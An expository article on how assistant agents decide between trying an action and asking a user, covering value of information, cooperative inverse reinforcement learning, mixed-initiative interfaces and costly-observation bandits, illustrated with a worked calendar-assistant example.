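# Acting to Learn and Asking to Learn What People Want

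## What are the two ways to learn what a person wants?

Anyone who acts for someone else, whether a secretary, a care robot or a calendar program, has to work out what that person wants. People seldom give a complete account of it, and an agent that pursues an incomplete account very competently can do a lot of damage. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) repeat a textbook example in which a vacuum robot, rewarded each time it cleans up dirt, does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) expects more capable machines to make the problem worse, because they exploit the gap between the stated goal and the intended one more effectively. He argues for systems that stay uncertain about the goal and respond to that uncertainty.

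An agent that is unsure what a person wants can act and watch what follows, or it can ask. Which is better depends on how burdensome a question is, how harmful a mistake would be, and how long the agent can use what it learns.

Suppose a software assistant manages a user's calendar. Every Monday brings a few invitations to routine meetings, mostly status updates. The assistant can decline them or accept them, and the user attends the ones it accepts. She may want those hours back, or she may attend because her colleagues notice who turns up. Each possibility is a candidate *objective*, which is what the person wants, written as a reward or utility (a number for each outcome). The agent should serve her objective but does not fully know it. Accepting is worth 0. A week of declining is worth +4 to her if she wants the hours back and −6 if she wants to be seen, where one point is worth about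 ten minutes of her time.

The assistant's *belief* is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible objectives, here 0.7 that she wants the hours back and 0.3 that she wants to be seen. When it gets new evidence, the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each objective by the chance of seeing that evidence if the objective were the true one, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of its utilities under the possible objectives, weighted by their probabilities. Declining has an expected utility of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1, so given its current belief the assistant should decline.

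If the assistant declines this Monday's invitations partly to see how she takes it, declining is a *trial action*. If it writes "Shall I decline the weekly status meetings for you?" and waits, that is a *question*, which papers often call a query. The *price* of the question includes the minute she spends on it, the interruption, and any harm from the delay while the organiser waits for a reply. *Deference* means leaving the decision to her by passing the invitations on undecided. A question can settle a whole class of decisions, whereas deference gives back one decision at a time, though the assistant may still learn from watching what she does with it. The *horizon* is the number of future decisions that the information can still improve. It is one for a single workshop and about fifty for a weekly meeting that runs all year.

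### Outcomes, reactions and answers

Suppose the assistant declines and then checks what it can measure without her: how many hours came free, whether the organiser moved the meeting, and whether the minutes record a decision her team made in her absence. These are all facts about the world. If the assistant knew that she cared only about free hours, it could score each trial itself and learn by repetition which meetings to drop. But it doesn't know that, and what it observes is equally probable under both objectives, so Bayes' rule leaves the 0.7 unchanged.

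In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, once play has begun, the robot can learn about the human's hidden objective only from the human's behaviour. The next state of the world depends on the present state and on what the human and the robot do, not on the objective, and the robot's record contains states and actions but no rewards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of update for a conversational assistant, in which the belief after several turns is the starting belief multiplied only by the probability of each of the user's actions.

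The initial state of the world can be evidence of what people want, because they have already shaped it. For example, if a user has accepted a status meeting every week for three years, that is weak evidence that she wants to be there. Facts that aren't evidence of what she wants can still affect the agent's choice. If nobody ever decides anything in the status meeting, declining does less harm to a user who wants to be present for decisions, so the expected utility of declining rises even though the agent's belief about her objective doesn't change.

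The assistant learns what she wants from how she reacts to a trial. She may accept the invitation again herself, write to complain, or do nothing. To learn from any of these, the assistant needs a model of how likely each reaction is under each objective. A common choice is the model in Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where the probability that a person takes an action rises exponentially with its value to her, and one parameter sets how much the observer trusts her to choose well.

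Even silence is evidence under such a model, though the conclusion is only as reliable as the model. Suppose a user who wants the hours back lets a declined week pass without comment 95 per cent of the time, and a user who wants to be seen notices and objects 60 per cent of the time. After one silent week, the assistant's probability that the user wants the hours back rises from 0.70 to about 0.85. A complaint would instead lower it from 0.70 to about 0.16. If the assistant had assumed that she reads every notification and always objects when she minds, it would have taken the same silence as proof that she wants the hours back.

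The assistant updates its belief from her answer to a question with the same arithmetic it uses for her other actions, since she is more likely to give that answer under some objectives than under others. But an answer comes before the assistant has changed the calendar, and the assistant chooses what to ask about. When the assistant instead tries something and gets it wrong, it has already inconvenienced her by the time she objects. Every question takes some of her time and attention, even in the seven cases in ten when the assistant's guess was right. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues combine both burdens in one function, with penalties for reading questions, writing replies and receiving the wrong action.

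### What a piece of information is worth

The standard way to weigh such downsides against what the agent learns comes from decision analysis, and Ronald Howard gave the classic treatment in 1966. The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a piece of evidence instead of before. The calculation is short for one week of the calendar if we assume she answers the question truthfully and leave out, for now, any downside of asking.

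| | She wants the hours back (0.7) | She wants to be seen (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decline | +4 | −6 | 1.0 |
| Ask, then do as she says | +4 | 0 | 2.8 |

The value of the answer is 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8, or about eighteen minutes of her time, so a question that takes less of her time than that is worth asking even for a single week. All of the gain comes from the case where she replies "no", which has probability 0.3 and lets the assistant avoid a loss of 6, for an expected gain of 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The answer adds nothing if she replies "yes, decline", because the assistant would have declined anyway.

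The value of an answer depends on the assistant's current belief. It falls to 0.6 when the belief is 0.9, and is highest, at 2.4, when the belief is 0.6, where accepting and declining are equally good. At 0.5, where the assistant is as unsure about her objective as it can be, the value is only 2.0. An answer is worth most when the options look equally good to the assistant, which may not be when it is most uncertain about the person.

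Evidence can therefore be informative without improving the decision. Suppose the assistant asks something vaguer, such as whether last week felt too full, and she says yes 60 per cent of the time if she wants the hours back and 40 per cent of the time if she wants to be seen. A yes moves the belief to 0.78 and a no moves it to 0.61. Both are above 0.6, so the assistant declines either way, and the expected utility stays at 1.0. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues make this objection to a popular method that picks questions by expected information gain, the expected fall in uncertainty. That method can give a high score to a question with no bearing on the task, and it ignores the burden of asking.

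According to a theorem usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, free information cannot make things worse on average. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, credits Leonard Savage with an earlier version and finds the idea in two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. An agent that has heard the answer could ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, with the same expected result. Since it picks the best action for each answer, it does at least that well after every answer, and its expected result is strictly better if some possible answer would change its mind. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, writes that the uninformed agent gets the maximum of an average, the informed agent gets the average of the maxima, and the first is never larger than the second. In the calendar example, the maximum of the averages is max(0,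 1) = 1, and the average of the maxima is 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8.

The evidence does not have to be clear-cut either. Skyrms reports that Paul Graves extended the result to experiences that shift some probabilities without making anything certain. An assistant that tries to read irritation in a short reply is in roughly this situation.

The assumptions matter more for an assistant than the proof does. Skyrms says that the agent must update correctly and then choose the best action, and must know in advance that it will. Finding out must also leave the situation unchanged. He gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. Trial actions can easily break this last assumption. If an assistant declines a one-off invitation to test whether the user minds, she can no longer accept it. Schwarz describes a reader who learns the villain's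 name before choosing between a crime novel and a biography. The information is free and true, but it spoils the novel. An assistant's question could also change the situation, for instance by making the user worry about absences she had never thought about.

The guarantee also applies to expected results, calculated with the agent's own probabilities. If an assistant treats silence as consent when the user has stopped reading its messages, it will calculate that the evidence is worth having and then act worse because of it.

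### When the average is enough

Now suppose that the user is on a long leave and the assistant will never get any feedback. Ramachandran and Amir proved that an agent in this position can ignore its uncertainty about the rewards and plan with their averages. They used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. The total reward of any policy, or rule for what to do in each state, is a weighted sum of the states' rewards, and the weights depend only on the policy and on how actions change the state. The expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. A policy therefore earns the same expected total under uncertain rewards as it would if every reward were known to equal its mean, so the policy that is best for the mean rewards is best overall. The assistant should decline every week, as it would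 if declining were certain to be worth +1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the result to a robot that has finished learning from a person and must work alone. In their example, the robot has to make paperclips or staples, and it has concluded that the person's relative preference for paperclips is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1/3. It should act as though the value were exactly 1/6.

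Suppose one assistant is certain that declining is worth +1, while another holds the earlier probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, which give declining the same average value. The two behave identically as long as nothing can be learned. If each can ask a question that lowers its payoff by 0.5, the certain assistant should not ask, but the uncertain one should, because it gains 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 by asking.

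The proof fails at the step that fixes the policy independently of the rewards. Once the user can reply, the assistant can follow the rule "decline if she says yes, accept if she says no", so its behavior varies with her objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) made this observation in *The Off-Switch Game* about a machine that a person may turn off. If the machine treats being switched off as evidence that its own estimate was wrong, it can have a reason to let the person decide, which they compare to the non-negative value of information.

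*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies an intermediate case, in which the agent will learn the true reward function after some time but can do nothing to learn it sooner. The agent does best by balancing expected reward against its ability to serve a range of possible objectives later. For example, if a user will be back in a month to say what she wants, her assistant has a reason to keep her seat on a committee with a waiting list, because the seat would be hard to get back.

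### Assistance games

An *assistance game* brings these pieces together in one model. In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Hadfield-Menell described it as a problem of sequential decisions with two players, a human and an AI system, who share one goal that only the human knows. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, is in his words its "simplest base case". Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple

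M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

and on the calendar its parts are as follows.

- S is the set of states of the world, here the calendar as it stands.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot. She can accept, decline, complain or reply; the assistant can accept, decline or ask.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both players' actions.
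- Θ is the set of possible objectives, and R assigns a reward to each combination of state, actions and objective θ.
- P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and objectives, which both players know.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A value near 1 corresponds to a long horizon.

In CIRL, the human sees a randomly drawn objective at the start and the robot does not, but both receive the same reward at every step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer need not add a bonus for either. Asking a question is one more action, and it carries a negative reward. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues adapt the tuple to conversation by making the message history part of the state. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the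 person's preference change from round to round, whereas CIRL keeps it fixed.

One way to solve such a game is to find the best pair of policies, one for each player, as if they could agree on a plan before the human learns her objective. Games in which two players hold private information are generally extremely hard to solve, but here only the human's objective, θ, is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the search to a problem with a single decision-maker and only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. They also warn that finding the best pair isn't enough to build a working assistant, because nobody can program the user to follow her policy.

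Researchers therefore usually fix a model of how the user behaves and plan the agent's actions around it. The game then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which the agent can't see part of the state, here the user's objective, and has only evidence about it. The agent keeps a belief about that objective and rates each action by its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the belief it is likely to hold afterward. It rates trying and asking the same way, and only the values of these two terms differ.

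As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses, what a robot should infer from a person's action depends on her whole policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. In the paperclip example, the person first makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one. Suppose θ, her relative liking for paperclips, is 0.49, so that a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she made whatever was best at that moment, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would infer a strong taste for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but a robot that understands why makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint solution she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. A person who ignored the robot would do so only when θ was exactly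 one half, so a robot with the wrong model of her would misread the same two items.

Planning over beliefs also takes a lot of computation. *AssistanceZero* (2025) notes that earlier work had mostly handled small games with about ten possible objectives or fewer, and it tackles an environment with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues consider exact planning infeasible when both objectives and messages are in ordinary language. Their assistant looks one step ahead. A language model proposes a few possible intents and simulates the user's replies, and the assistant asks only if it estimates that asking, after accounting for its downsides, is worth more than acting at once.

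## When does trying an action pay better than asking about it?

The assistant of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues looks one step ahead to choose between asking and acting, and programs have done something similar for decades. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scheduled meetings from email. Whenever a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about a thousand messages to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something or see her calendar. It then did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened her calendar and drafted an appointment for her to check.

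### Act, ask or leave it alone

Horvitz's rule needs a utility for each of four outcomes, since the program either acts or doesn't, and the user either wanted it to or didn't. The expected utilities of acting and of doing nothing are both straight lines when plotted against p, the probability that the user wants the action. They cross at a threshold Horvitz calls p*, and the program should act only when p is above p*.

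Suppose the assistant from the calendar example is looking at an invitation to a short status call. Declining saves the user 10 minutes if she wants to skip the call and loses her 20 if she doesn't, and leaving the invitation alone is worth 0. If p is the probability that she wants to skip it, declining has an expected utility of 10p − 20(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 2/3. The threshold here is the loss from a wrong action divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a right one.

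A question adds a third line. If it takes 2 minutes of her time and she always answers correctly, asking is worth 10p − 2, because the assistant declines only when she wants it to. Asking is then best when p is between 0.2 and 0.9. Below that range the assistant should leave the invitation alone, and above it decline without asking. If she answers wrongly one time in ten, the range shrinks to between about 0.36 and 0.84. If the question takes more than 6⅔ minutes, asking is never best, even with perfect answers.

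Horvitz points out that the thresholds should change with the user's circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when she is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. Withholding help she wants does more harm when she is in a hurry, so the threshold should be lower. Horvitz's data from several users showed that people took longer to be ready for an offer of help when a message was longer, so LookOut adjusted its delay to the length of the message. If the user ignored a question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on how likely she was to want the service, then apologised and disappeared. Users could set the two thresholds themselves. Horvitz describes the design and the timing data but does not test the thresholds against any other rule.

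### A model with a price, a loss and a horizon

Horvitz's rule evaluates each decision on its own. LookOut kept learning by recording which messages led people to open their calendars, but its utilities did not include the value of that learning. With a weekly invitation, that value can be large, since the assistant can use the result of a trial this Monday on every Monday that follows.

The model below adds those later weeks. It is an original illustration with invented numbers, so it shows how the quantities interact but does not describe any real assistant.

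- Declining saves the user g = 10 minutes in each week if she wants it, and costs her L = 20 minutes in a week if she doesn't.
- The assistant's belief that she wants it is p = 0.7.
- The invitation will arrive for N weeks.
- One declined week is enough to reveal the truth.
- A question costs her c minutes, and she answers it correctly with probability q. After a "no" the assistant leaves the invitations alone for good. After a "yes" it declines, and if the answer was wrong it finds out in the first week.

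If the assistant tries first, it gains Ng minutes for her when she wants the invitations declined. When she doesn't, it loses L once and stops. The expected value is

pNg − (1 − p)L = 7N − 6.

If the assistant asks first, it gains the same Ng only when she wants the invitations declined and also says so, which has probability pq. It loses L only when she doesn't want them declined but says "yes" by mistake, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The expected value is

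pqNg − (1 − p)(1 − q)L − c.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the assistant should ask first when

c < q(1 − p)L − Np(1 − q)g.

The term q(1 − p)L is the loss that a correct "no" prevents in a single week. The term Np(1 − q)g accounts for the ten minutes she loses in every remaining week if she says "no" by mistake and the assistant never declines again.

If her answers are always right, the second term is zero and the limit is 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes, whether the invitation comes for one week or a hundred. The assistant would learn exactly the same thing from a trial as from her answer, so asking can save only the expected loss in the first week.

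With q = 0.9, the limit becomes 5.4 − 0.7N. A 2-minute question is worth asking if there are four or fewer weeks of invitations, because the limit at four weeks is 2.6 minutes. With five or more weeks, the limit is at most 1.9 minutes, so the assistant should decline and see what happens.

Over eight weeks or more, asking doesn't help, even if it is free, because the assistant would try declining whatever she said. A "no" lowers its belief from 0.7 to about 0.21. Over eight weeks, declining after a "no" still has an expected gain of 0.21 × 80, or about 16.5 minutes, against an expected loss of 0.79 × 20, or about 15.9.

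Few people would put up with an assistant that declined a meeting after they had told it not to. The model reaches this conclusion because a failed trial costs her 20 minutes and nothing afterwards. Suppose instead that she trusts the assistant less after a failure and takes some other task away from it, which loses her v minutes of help in each remaining week. A failed trial now costs L + (N − 1)v, and the assistant should ask first when

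c < q(1 − p)[L + (N − 1)v] − Np(1 − q)g.

The table gives the limit, which is the largest burden of asking, in minutes, at which asking first is still the better choice. With q = 0.9, each extra week changes this limit by 0.27v − 0.7, so a longer horizon favours trying when v is below about 2.6 minutes a week and asking when v is above that.

| Weeks (N) | Perfect answers, v = 0 | q = 0.9, v = 0 | q = 0.9, v = 2 | q = 0.9, v = 5 |
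|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| 8 | 6.0 | 0 | 3.6 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 | 36.6 |

Even at v = 2, the 2-minute question is worth asking for up to 17 weeks of invitations instead of four. With v = 5 and a year of meetings, one failed trial loses the user about four hours of other help, so avoiding the risk would be worth half an hour of her time. Whether a long horizon favours trying or asking depends on whether a mistaken "no" goes unrevisited for longer than she holds a failed trial against the assistant.

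### When neither pays, and when the answer comes late

At p = 0.7, trying is always better than doing nothing. But at p = 0.3, the assistant thinks she probably doesn't want the invitations declined, and with v back at 0, a single trial has an expected value of 3 − 14 = −11 minutes. A question that she answers correctly nine times in ten is worth 1.3 minutes before subtracting the time it takes her to answer. If that takes 2 minutes, the assistant should leave a one-off invitation alone. With two weeks of invitations, the same question has a net value of 2 minutes. Asking remains the best choice up to 35 weeks, after which the assistant should try first.

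Discounting later weeks has the same effect as having fewer meetings. If each week counts γ times as much as the week before, N in the formula for v = 0 becomes 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which never exceeds 1/(1 − γ). For the 2-minute question with q = 0.9 and p = 0.7, the assistant should start trying when this sum passes about 4.86. That takes seven weeks with γ = 0.9, compared with five without discounting. With γ = 0.75 the sum never exceeds 4, so the assistant should ask first however long the meetings go on. The same arithmetic applies when the number of meetings is unknown. If the organiser has a one-in-four chance of ending the series after each meeting, the expected number of meetings is four.

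A long delay can outweigh the benefit of asking. If the user takes a week to reply and attends the call in the meantime, she loses an expected 0.7 × 10 = 7 minutes, which is more than the 6 minutes that even a perfect answer is worth. The assistant should therefore not wait a week, even if the answer is always right and asking has no other drawback. But it may be able to keep working while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that is missing a requirement and can keep searching for it after sending a question. If sending a question has little downside and another search is likely enough to succeed, the agent does best to ask at once and keep searching until the person is available.

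### One answer for many cases

An answer can also cover more than one meeting. Suppose the same preference governs ten weekly calls. Without asking, the assistant can decline all ten, with an expected loss of 60 minutes in the first week. It can also decline one and wait for the result, which risks only 6 minutes but gives up an expected 9 × 7 = 63 minutes of savings on the other nine. Declining all ten is slightly better, so a perfect answer is worth up to 60 minutes, ten times as much as for one meeting.

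If she answers correctly nine times in ten, it pays to combine the two methods. After a "yes" the assistant should decline all ten calls. After a "no" it should decline just one, to check. The expected shortfall compared with knowing the truth from the start is then 17.7 minutes, made up of

- 6 minutes for following a mistaken "yes" on all ten calls,
- 5.4 minutes for testing a "no" that was correct, and
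- 6.3 minutes for keeping nine calls for one more week after a mistaken "no".

Without a question the shortfall is 60 minutes, so the question is worth about 42 minutes. This holds for any horizon of two weeks or more, because a mistaken "no" now lasts only one week. With a single call the assistant cannot test the "no" afterward, since testing it on that call is the same as trying first.

At the other extreme, nothing the assistant learns in one case helps with the next. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves a result for a setting in which some fraction of tasks are ambiguous, meaning that everything the agent has seen so far still leaves a fixed minimum chance of error. An agent that never asks before acting makes errors in proportion to the number of ambiguous tasks, however long it works for the person. If it asks k questions about each ambiguous task, and each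 question divides the remaining possibilities into m equal parts, the chance of error falls to m^(−k) or less. Three yes-or-no questions would cut it to at most one in eight. In the calendar model, every ambiguous task has a horizon of one, where asking compares best with trying if failures leave no lasting harm. The proof counts errors but not the burden of questions, so it does not show when asking is worthwhile.

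### Paying to see the result of a trial

In the calendar model, a trial reveals the truth without taking any of the user's time, as though she always reacted. If she says nothing, the assistant may have to ask afterwards whether it did the right thing, which takes r minutes of her time, with r below 6. Trying first then takes r more minutes, so with perfect answers and a horizon of two weeks or more, the longest that asking beforehand can take and still be worthwhile rises from 6 minutes to 6 + r. If she can judge the matter as easily before the trial as after it, the assistant should ask before.

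People can often judge only what has already happened, and *active reinforcement learning* studies this case. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward that it sees after each action. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) let the agent see the reward only if it asks, and each request subtracts an amount c from its score. Rewards count towards the score whether or not the agent sees them, and the agent tries to maximise that score. The setup is meant for tasks such as driving in a busy city, where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write a formula for it, and where each judgment takes somebody's labour.

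Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial that compares two treatments. The treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate each additional patient costs £5,000. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. At some point another evaluation is no longer worth £5,000, but ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't account for that cost.

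The simplest version is a *multi-armed bandit*, where an agent repeatedly chooses among several options whose average rewards it doesn't know. Krueger and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the reward the agent would have earned by always choosing the best option, minus the reward it did earn, plus the total penalty for its observations. To minimise regret, the agent needs to know the value of an observation over all remaining rounds.

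Even in a bandit with rewards of only 0 or 1, calculating the best plan exactly is infeasible. The agent's belief depends on how many successes and failures it has observed for each option, and the calculation has to cover every combination of these counts that could arise. With K options and n rounds, the number of combinations grows as n^(2K). That is about a billion for two treatments and 200 patients, and about 10⁴⁸ for six options and 10,000 rounds.

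Valuing observations one at a time is much easier, but it gives the wrong answer. Suppose option A has succeeded seven times in ten and option B four times in ten. A will still look better after any single new observation, so that observation changes no decision and has no value by itself. But twenty more observations could show that B is better, so an agent that values them one at a time will stop gathering them too early.

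### Why the usual ways of exploring fail

Reinforcement learning has standard methods for making an agent try unfamiliar actions, but most of them fail when each observation carries a penalty. One method is optimism, in which the agent acts as if each uncertain reward were as high as the evidence allows. Because the agent treats these estimates as certain, it expects to learn nothing from an observation and never makes one. Another is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible world at random according to its beliefs and does whatever would be best in that world. It never makes an observation either, because it treats the sampled world as certain.

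Schulze and Evans add that an agent that learns the value of each action from experience learns never to observe, because an observed action always earns c less than the same action unobserved. Krueger and colleagues also rule out bandit methods that score each option separately and choose the highest, because the right choice between two options can depend on the value of a third.

*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes an agent in a corridor with a small coin nearby on the left and a large coin far away on the right. The agent can't see what a coin is worth unless it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts by assuming that both coins are equally valuable. It never pushes the button, so it never learns otherwise and keeps collecting the nearer, smaller coin. The best long-run plan is to collect the large coin without pushing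 the button, but to discover this the agent must first push the button, which looks like a waste.

Krueger and colleagues argue that the best strategy for a bandit is to pay for observations for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips an observation in one round enters the next with the same information and one round fewer in which to use it, so observing becomes less valuable. To decide when to stop, their *mind-changing cost heuristic* estimates how many observations in a row it would take for the second-best option to overtake the best one. The agent keeps observing as long as the cost of that many observations is less than a chosen multiple of the regret it expects if it commits now.

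They tested the heuristic on bandits with 10,000 rounds, at prices of 2 and 50 per observation. It never quite beat all the other methods, but it was more robust to changes in price. Two of the other methods ignored the price and sometimes did badly as a result.

In larger problems, where actions also change the agent's situation, some rewards are not worth knowing. Every game of chess begins from the same position, so learning how much that position is worth cannot improve any move. Krueger and colleagues compared two approaches in small test environments. One simulates different numbers of observations per action in worlds drawn from the agent's beliefs and picks the best number. The other estimates the value of knowing each reward separately, and it did better in an environment where most states were unavoidable, because it did not observe their rewards. The simulation approach did better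 in a chain of states, where agents that valued each reward separately earned more but made so many observations that the penalties left them worse off. When the penalty for observing was high, an agent that never observed anything did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues warn that these tests are not a rigorous evaluation of their methods.

### Planning far enough ahead to recover the price

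Schulze and Evans took a more general approach. They treated the agent's belief as part of its situation, as the planning models for assistance games do, so giving up some reward for an observation becomes a move to a better-informed state. The agent can then search through simulated futures to decide whether to make that trade. Schulze and Evans started from an existing search algorithm called BAMCP, which in theory finds the best possible policy for the agent's beliefs if it can run unlimited simulations.

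In a test with two options that succeeded 20 and 80 per cent of the time and a price of 0.5 per observation, BAMCP almost never paid to observe. An ideal agent with 30 rounds to play would certainly pay in the first few. An observation is worth its price only if the agent uses what it learned in many later rounds. BAMCP simulated those later rounds with a simple policy that did not learn from the simulated observations, so in nearly every simulation the agent paid the price and then did not use the information.

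The improved version, BAMCP++, uses a policy that learns during each simulation, and it averages several simulations before it gives up on an action. With more than 15 rounds, it came close to the best achievable result in the two-option test. With fewer rounds, it still made mistakes. At 15 rounds, it wrongly rated not paying for an observation as better, even after 100,000 simulations, because an observation was worth its price only if the agent then played almost perfectly.

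On 25 random problems with five states and three actions, BAMCP++ earned an average of 60.2. A simple learning agent that observed the reward for each action the first few times it took that action earned 55.7, and an agent using a version of the mind-changing heuristic earned 48.5. The ranking changed on longer problems. In the hardest test, with ten states and 50 episodes, BAMCP++ earned 32.9 and the simple agent earned 42.9. BAMCP++ still ran the same number of simulations at each step, although there were far more possible futures. The simple agent gave up reward to observe indiscriminately, but it had more time to benefit from what it learned. Schulze and Evans add that their test problems suited the simple agent, since rewards varied by similar amounts everywhere and a fixed number of observations per action was about right.

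### How much to observe

Later work on bandits gives up exact planning and studies how the lowest achievable regret depends on the cost c of observing a reward and the number of rounds T. *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations* (Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues, 2023) proves that regret must grow at least in proportion to c^(1/3)T^(2/3). When observations are free, it need only grow as the square root of T.

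If we ignore constants and logarithms, it takes about 1/Δ² observations to tell apart two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, at a total price of c/Δ². Choosing the worse option and staying with it loses TΔ. The price and the loss are equal when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3), and smaller differences aren't worth detecting. At that point the loss is T × (c/T)^(1/3) = c^(1/3)T^(2/3). One of their algorithms commits to an option once it is confident that no other option is better by more than about (c/T)^(1/3).

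Another of Tucker and colleagues' algorithms decides in advance to observe the first (TK/2c)^(2/3) rounds, where T is the horizon, c is the cost of an observation, and K is a constant that depends on the bandit method used. Making c eight times larger cuts the number of observations to a quarter, and making T eight times larger quadruples it. In the calendar model, the horizon made no difference to what a perfect answer was worth, because a trial would have revealed the same thing for free. Here the agent has no free way to learn, so a longer horizon always justifies more observations. Tucker and colleagues also note that BAMCP++ takes far more computation than their methods, and that Schulze and Evans tested it only on bandits of up to 40 rounds.

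Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, prove that an agent in this kind of bandit loses nothing by making all its observations first and then repeating a single option. Given any other policy, they move its observed rounds to the front, then pick one of its unobserved choices at random and repeat it for the remaining rounds. This does not increase the expected regret. The proof assumes that unobserved rounds teach the agent nothing and that the rewards do not drift. A user whose wishes change breaks the second assumption, since her January answers may be out of date by June.

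Schur and colleagues also let the effort of judging vary between options and let one observation inform the agent about related options. In evaluating AI systems, for example, a person can easily judge a short factual reply but needs expert effort to check a long legal argument or a piece of code. They show that an agent can skip a difficult judgment if it can infer the answer from easier ones. The problem is hard when easy judgments reveal little about the options that are difficult to judge. In the ten-calls example, the agent would ask about the call that is easiest for the user to judge, provided that her answer carries over to the others. *Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) extends paid observations to choices that depend on the features of each new situation.

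### Agents that can both watch and ask

In active reinforcement learning, the agent gives up some reward to see the result of its own action. The calendar assistant can watch what follows from its actions and can also ask the user directly. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a bandit agent that sees the reward of each action for free and can also pay a human rater to say which of two actions is better. It considers paying only when its two best options have nearly equal expected rewards, which is also when an answer was worth most in the calendar example. So far, the evidence for this agent is a preliminary experiment without a theoretical analysis.

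Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, apply the value of information to a robot that asks questions while it works. The robot learns in advance to do many versions of a task, such as driving with different preferences about lane, speed and following distance. On the road it keeps a belief about which version the person wants. At each step it estimates, for pairs of actions, how much better it would do if the person told it which one they preferred. It asks the most valuable question if that question's estimated value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise acts on its current belief.

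This estimate is short-sighted in two ways. It assumes the robot will ask nothing more during the run, which overstates the importance of the present question. It also averages the value of each action over the possible preferences as though the robot would know the right one afterwards, which makes the robot too confident about the future. Myers and colleagues suggest the errors may partly cancel out.

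In a driving simulation with simulated people, their robot scored higher on average and asked fewer questions than one that asked at random times and one that asked whenever it was very uncertain about the value of its best action. The second comparison supports the earlier point that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. Participants in a user study also preferred their robot's questions and driving. However, the researchers set the threshold to produce the number of questions they wanted, so the experiment does not show how much a question burdens a driver or whether the robot asked the right number.

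### When nobody is there to judge

Most of these models assume that the agent can always get an answer by giving up some reward. Parisi and colleagues use a broader model, the *monitored Markov decision process*, in which a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor can be a person who answers when asked, as in active reinforcement learning, or a camera that covers only part of a building. The agent's actions can affect what it can see later, so it may have to plan a route to a place where somebody can judge its work. Their method, which does not depend on optimism, occasionally has the agent head for the action it has tried least often, and does so less often as the agent gains experience.

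Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does, for example if the only supervisor never works in the evening. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, have the agent assume the worst about any reward it has never seen. An agent that did this from the start would avoid unfamiliar actions and never learn which rewards it could have seen. Their agent therefore spends some episodes trying to uncover unseen rewards and others earning as much as it can under the cautious assumption. This method did better than the earlier one by Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 test problems and about as well on the other five.

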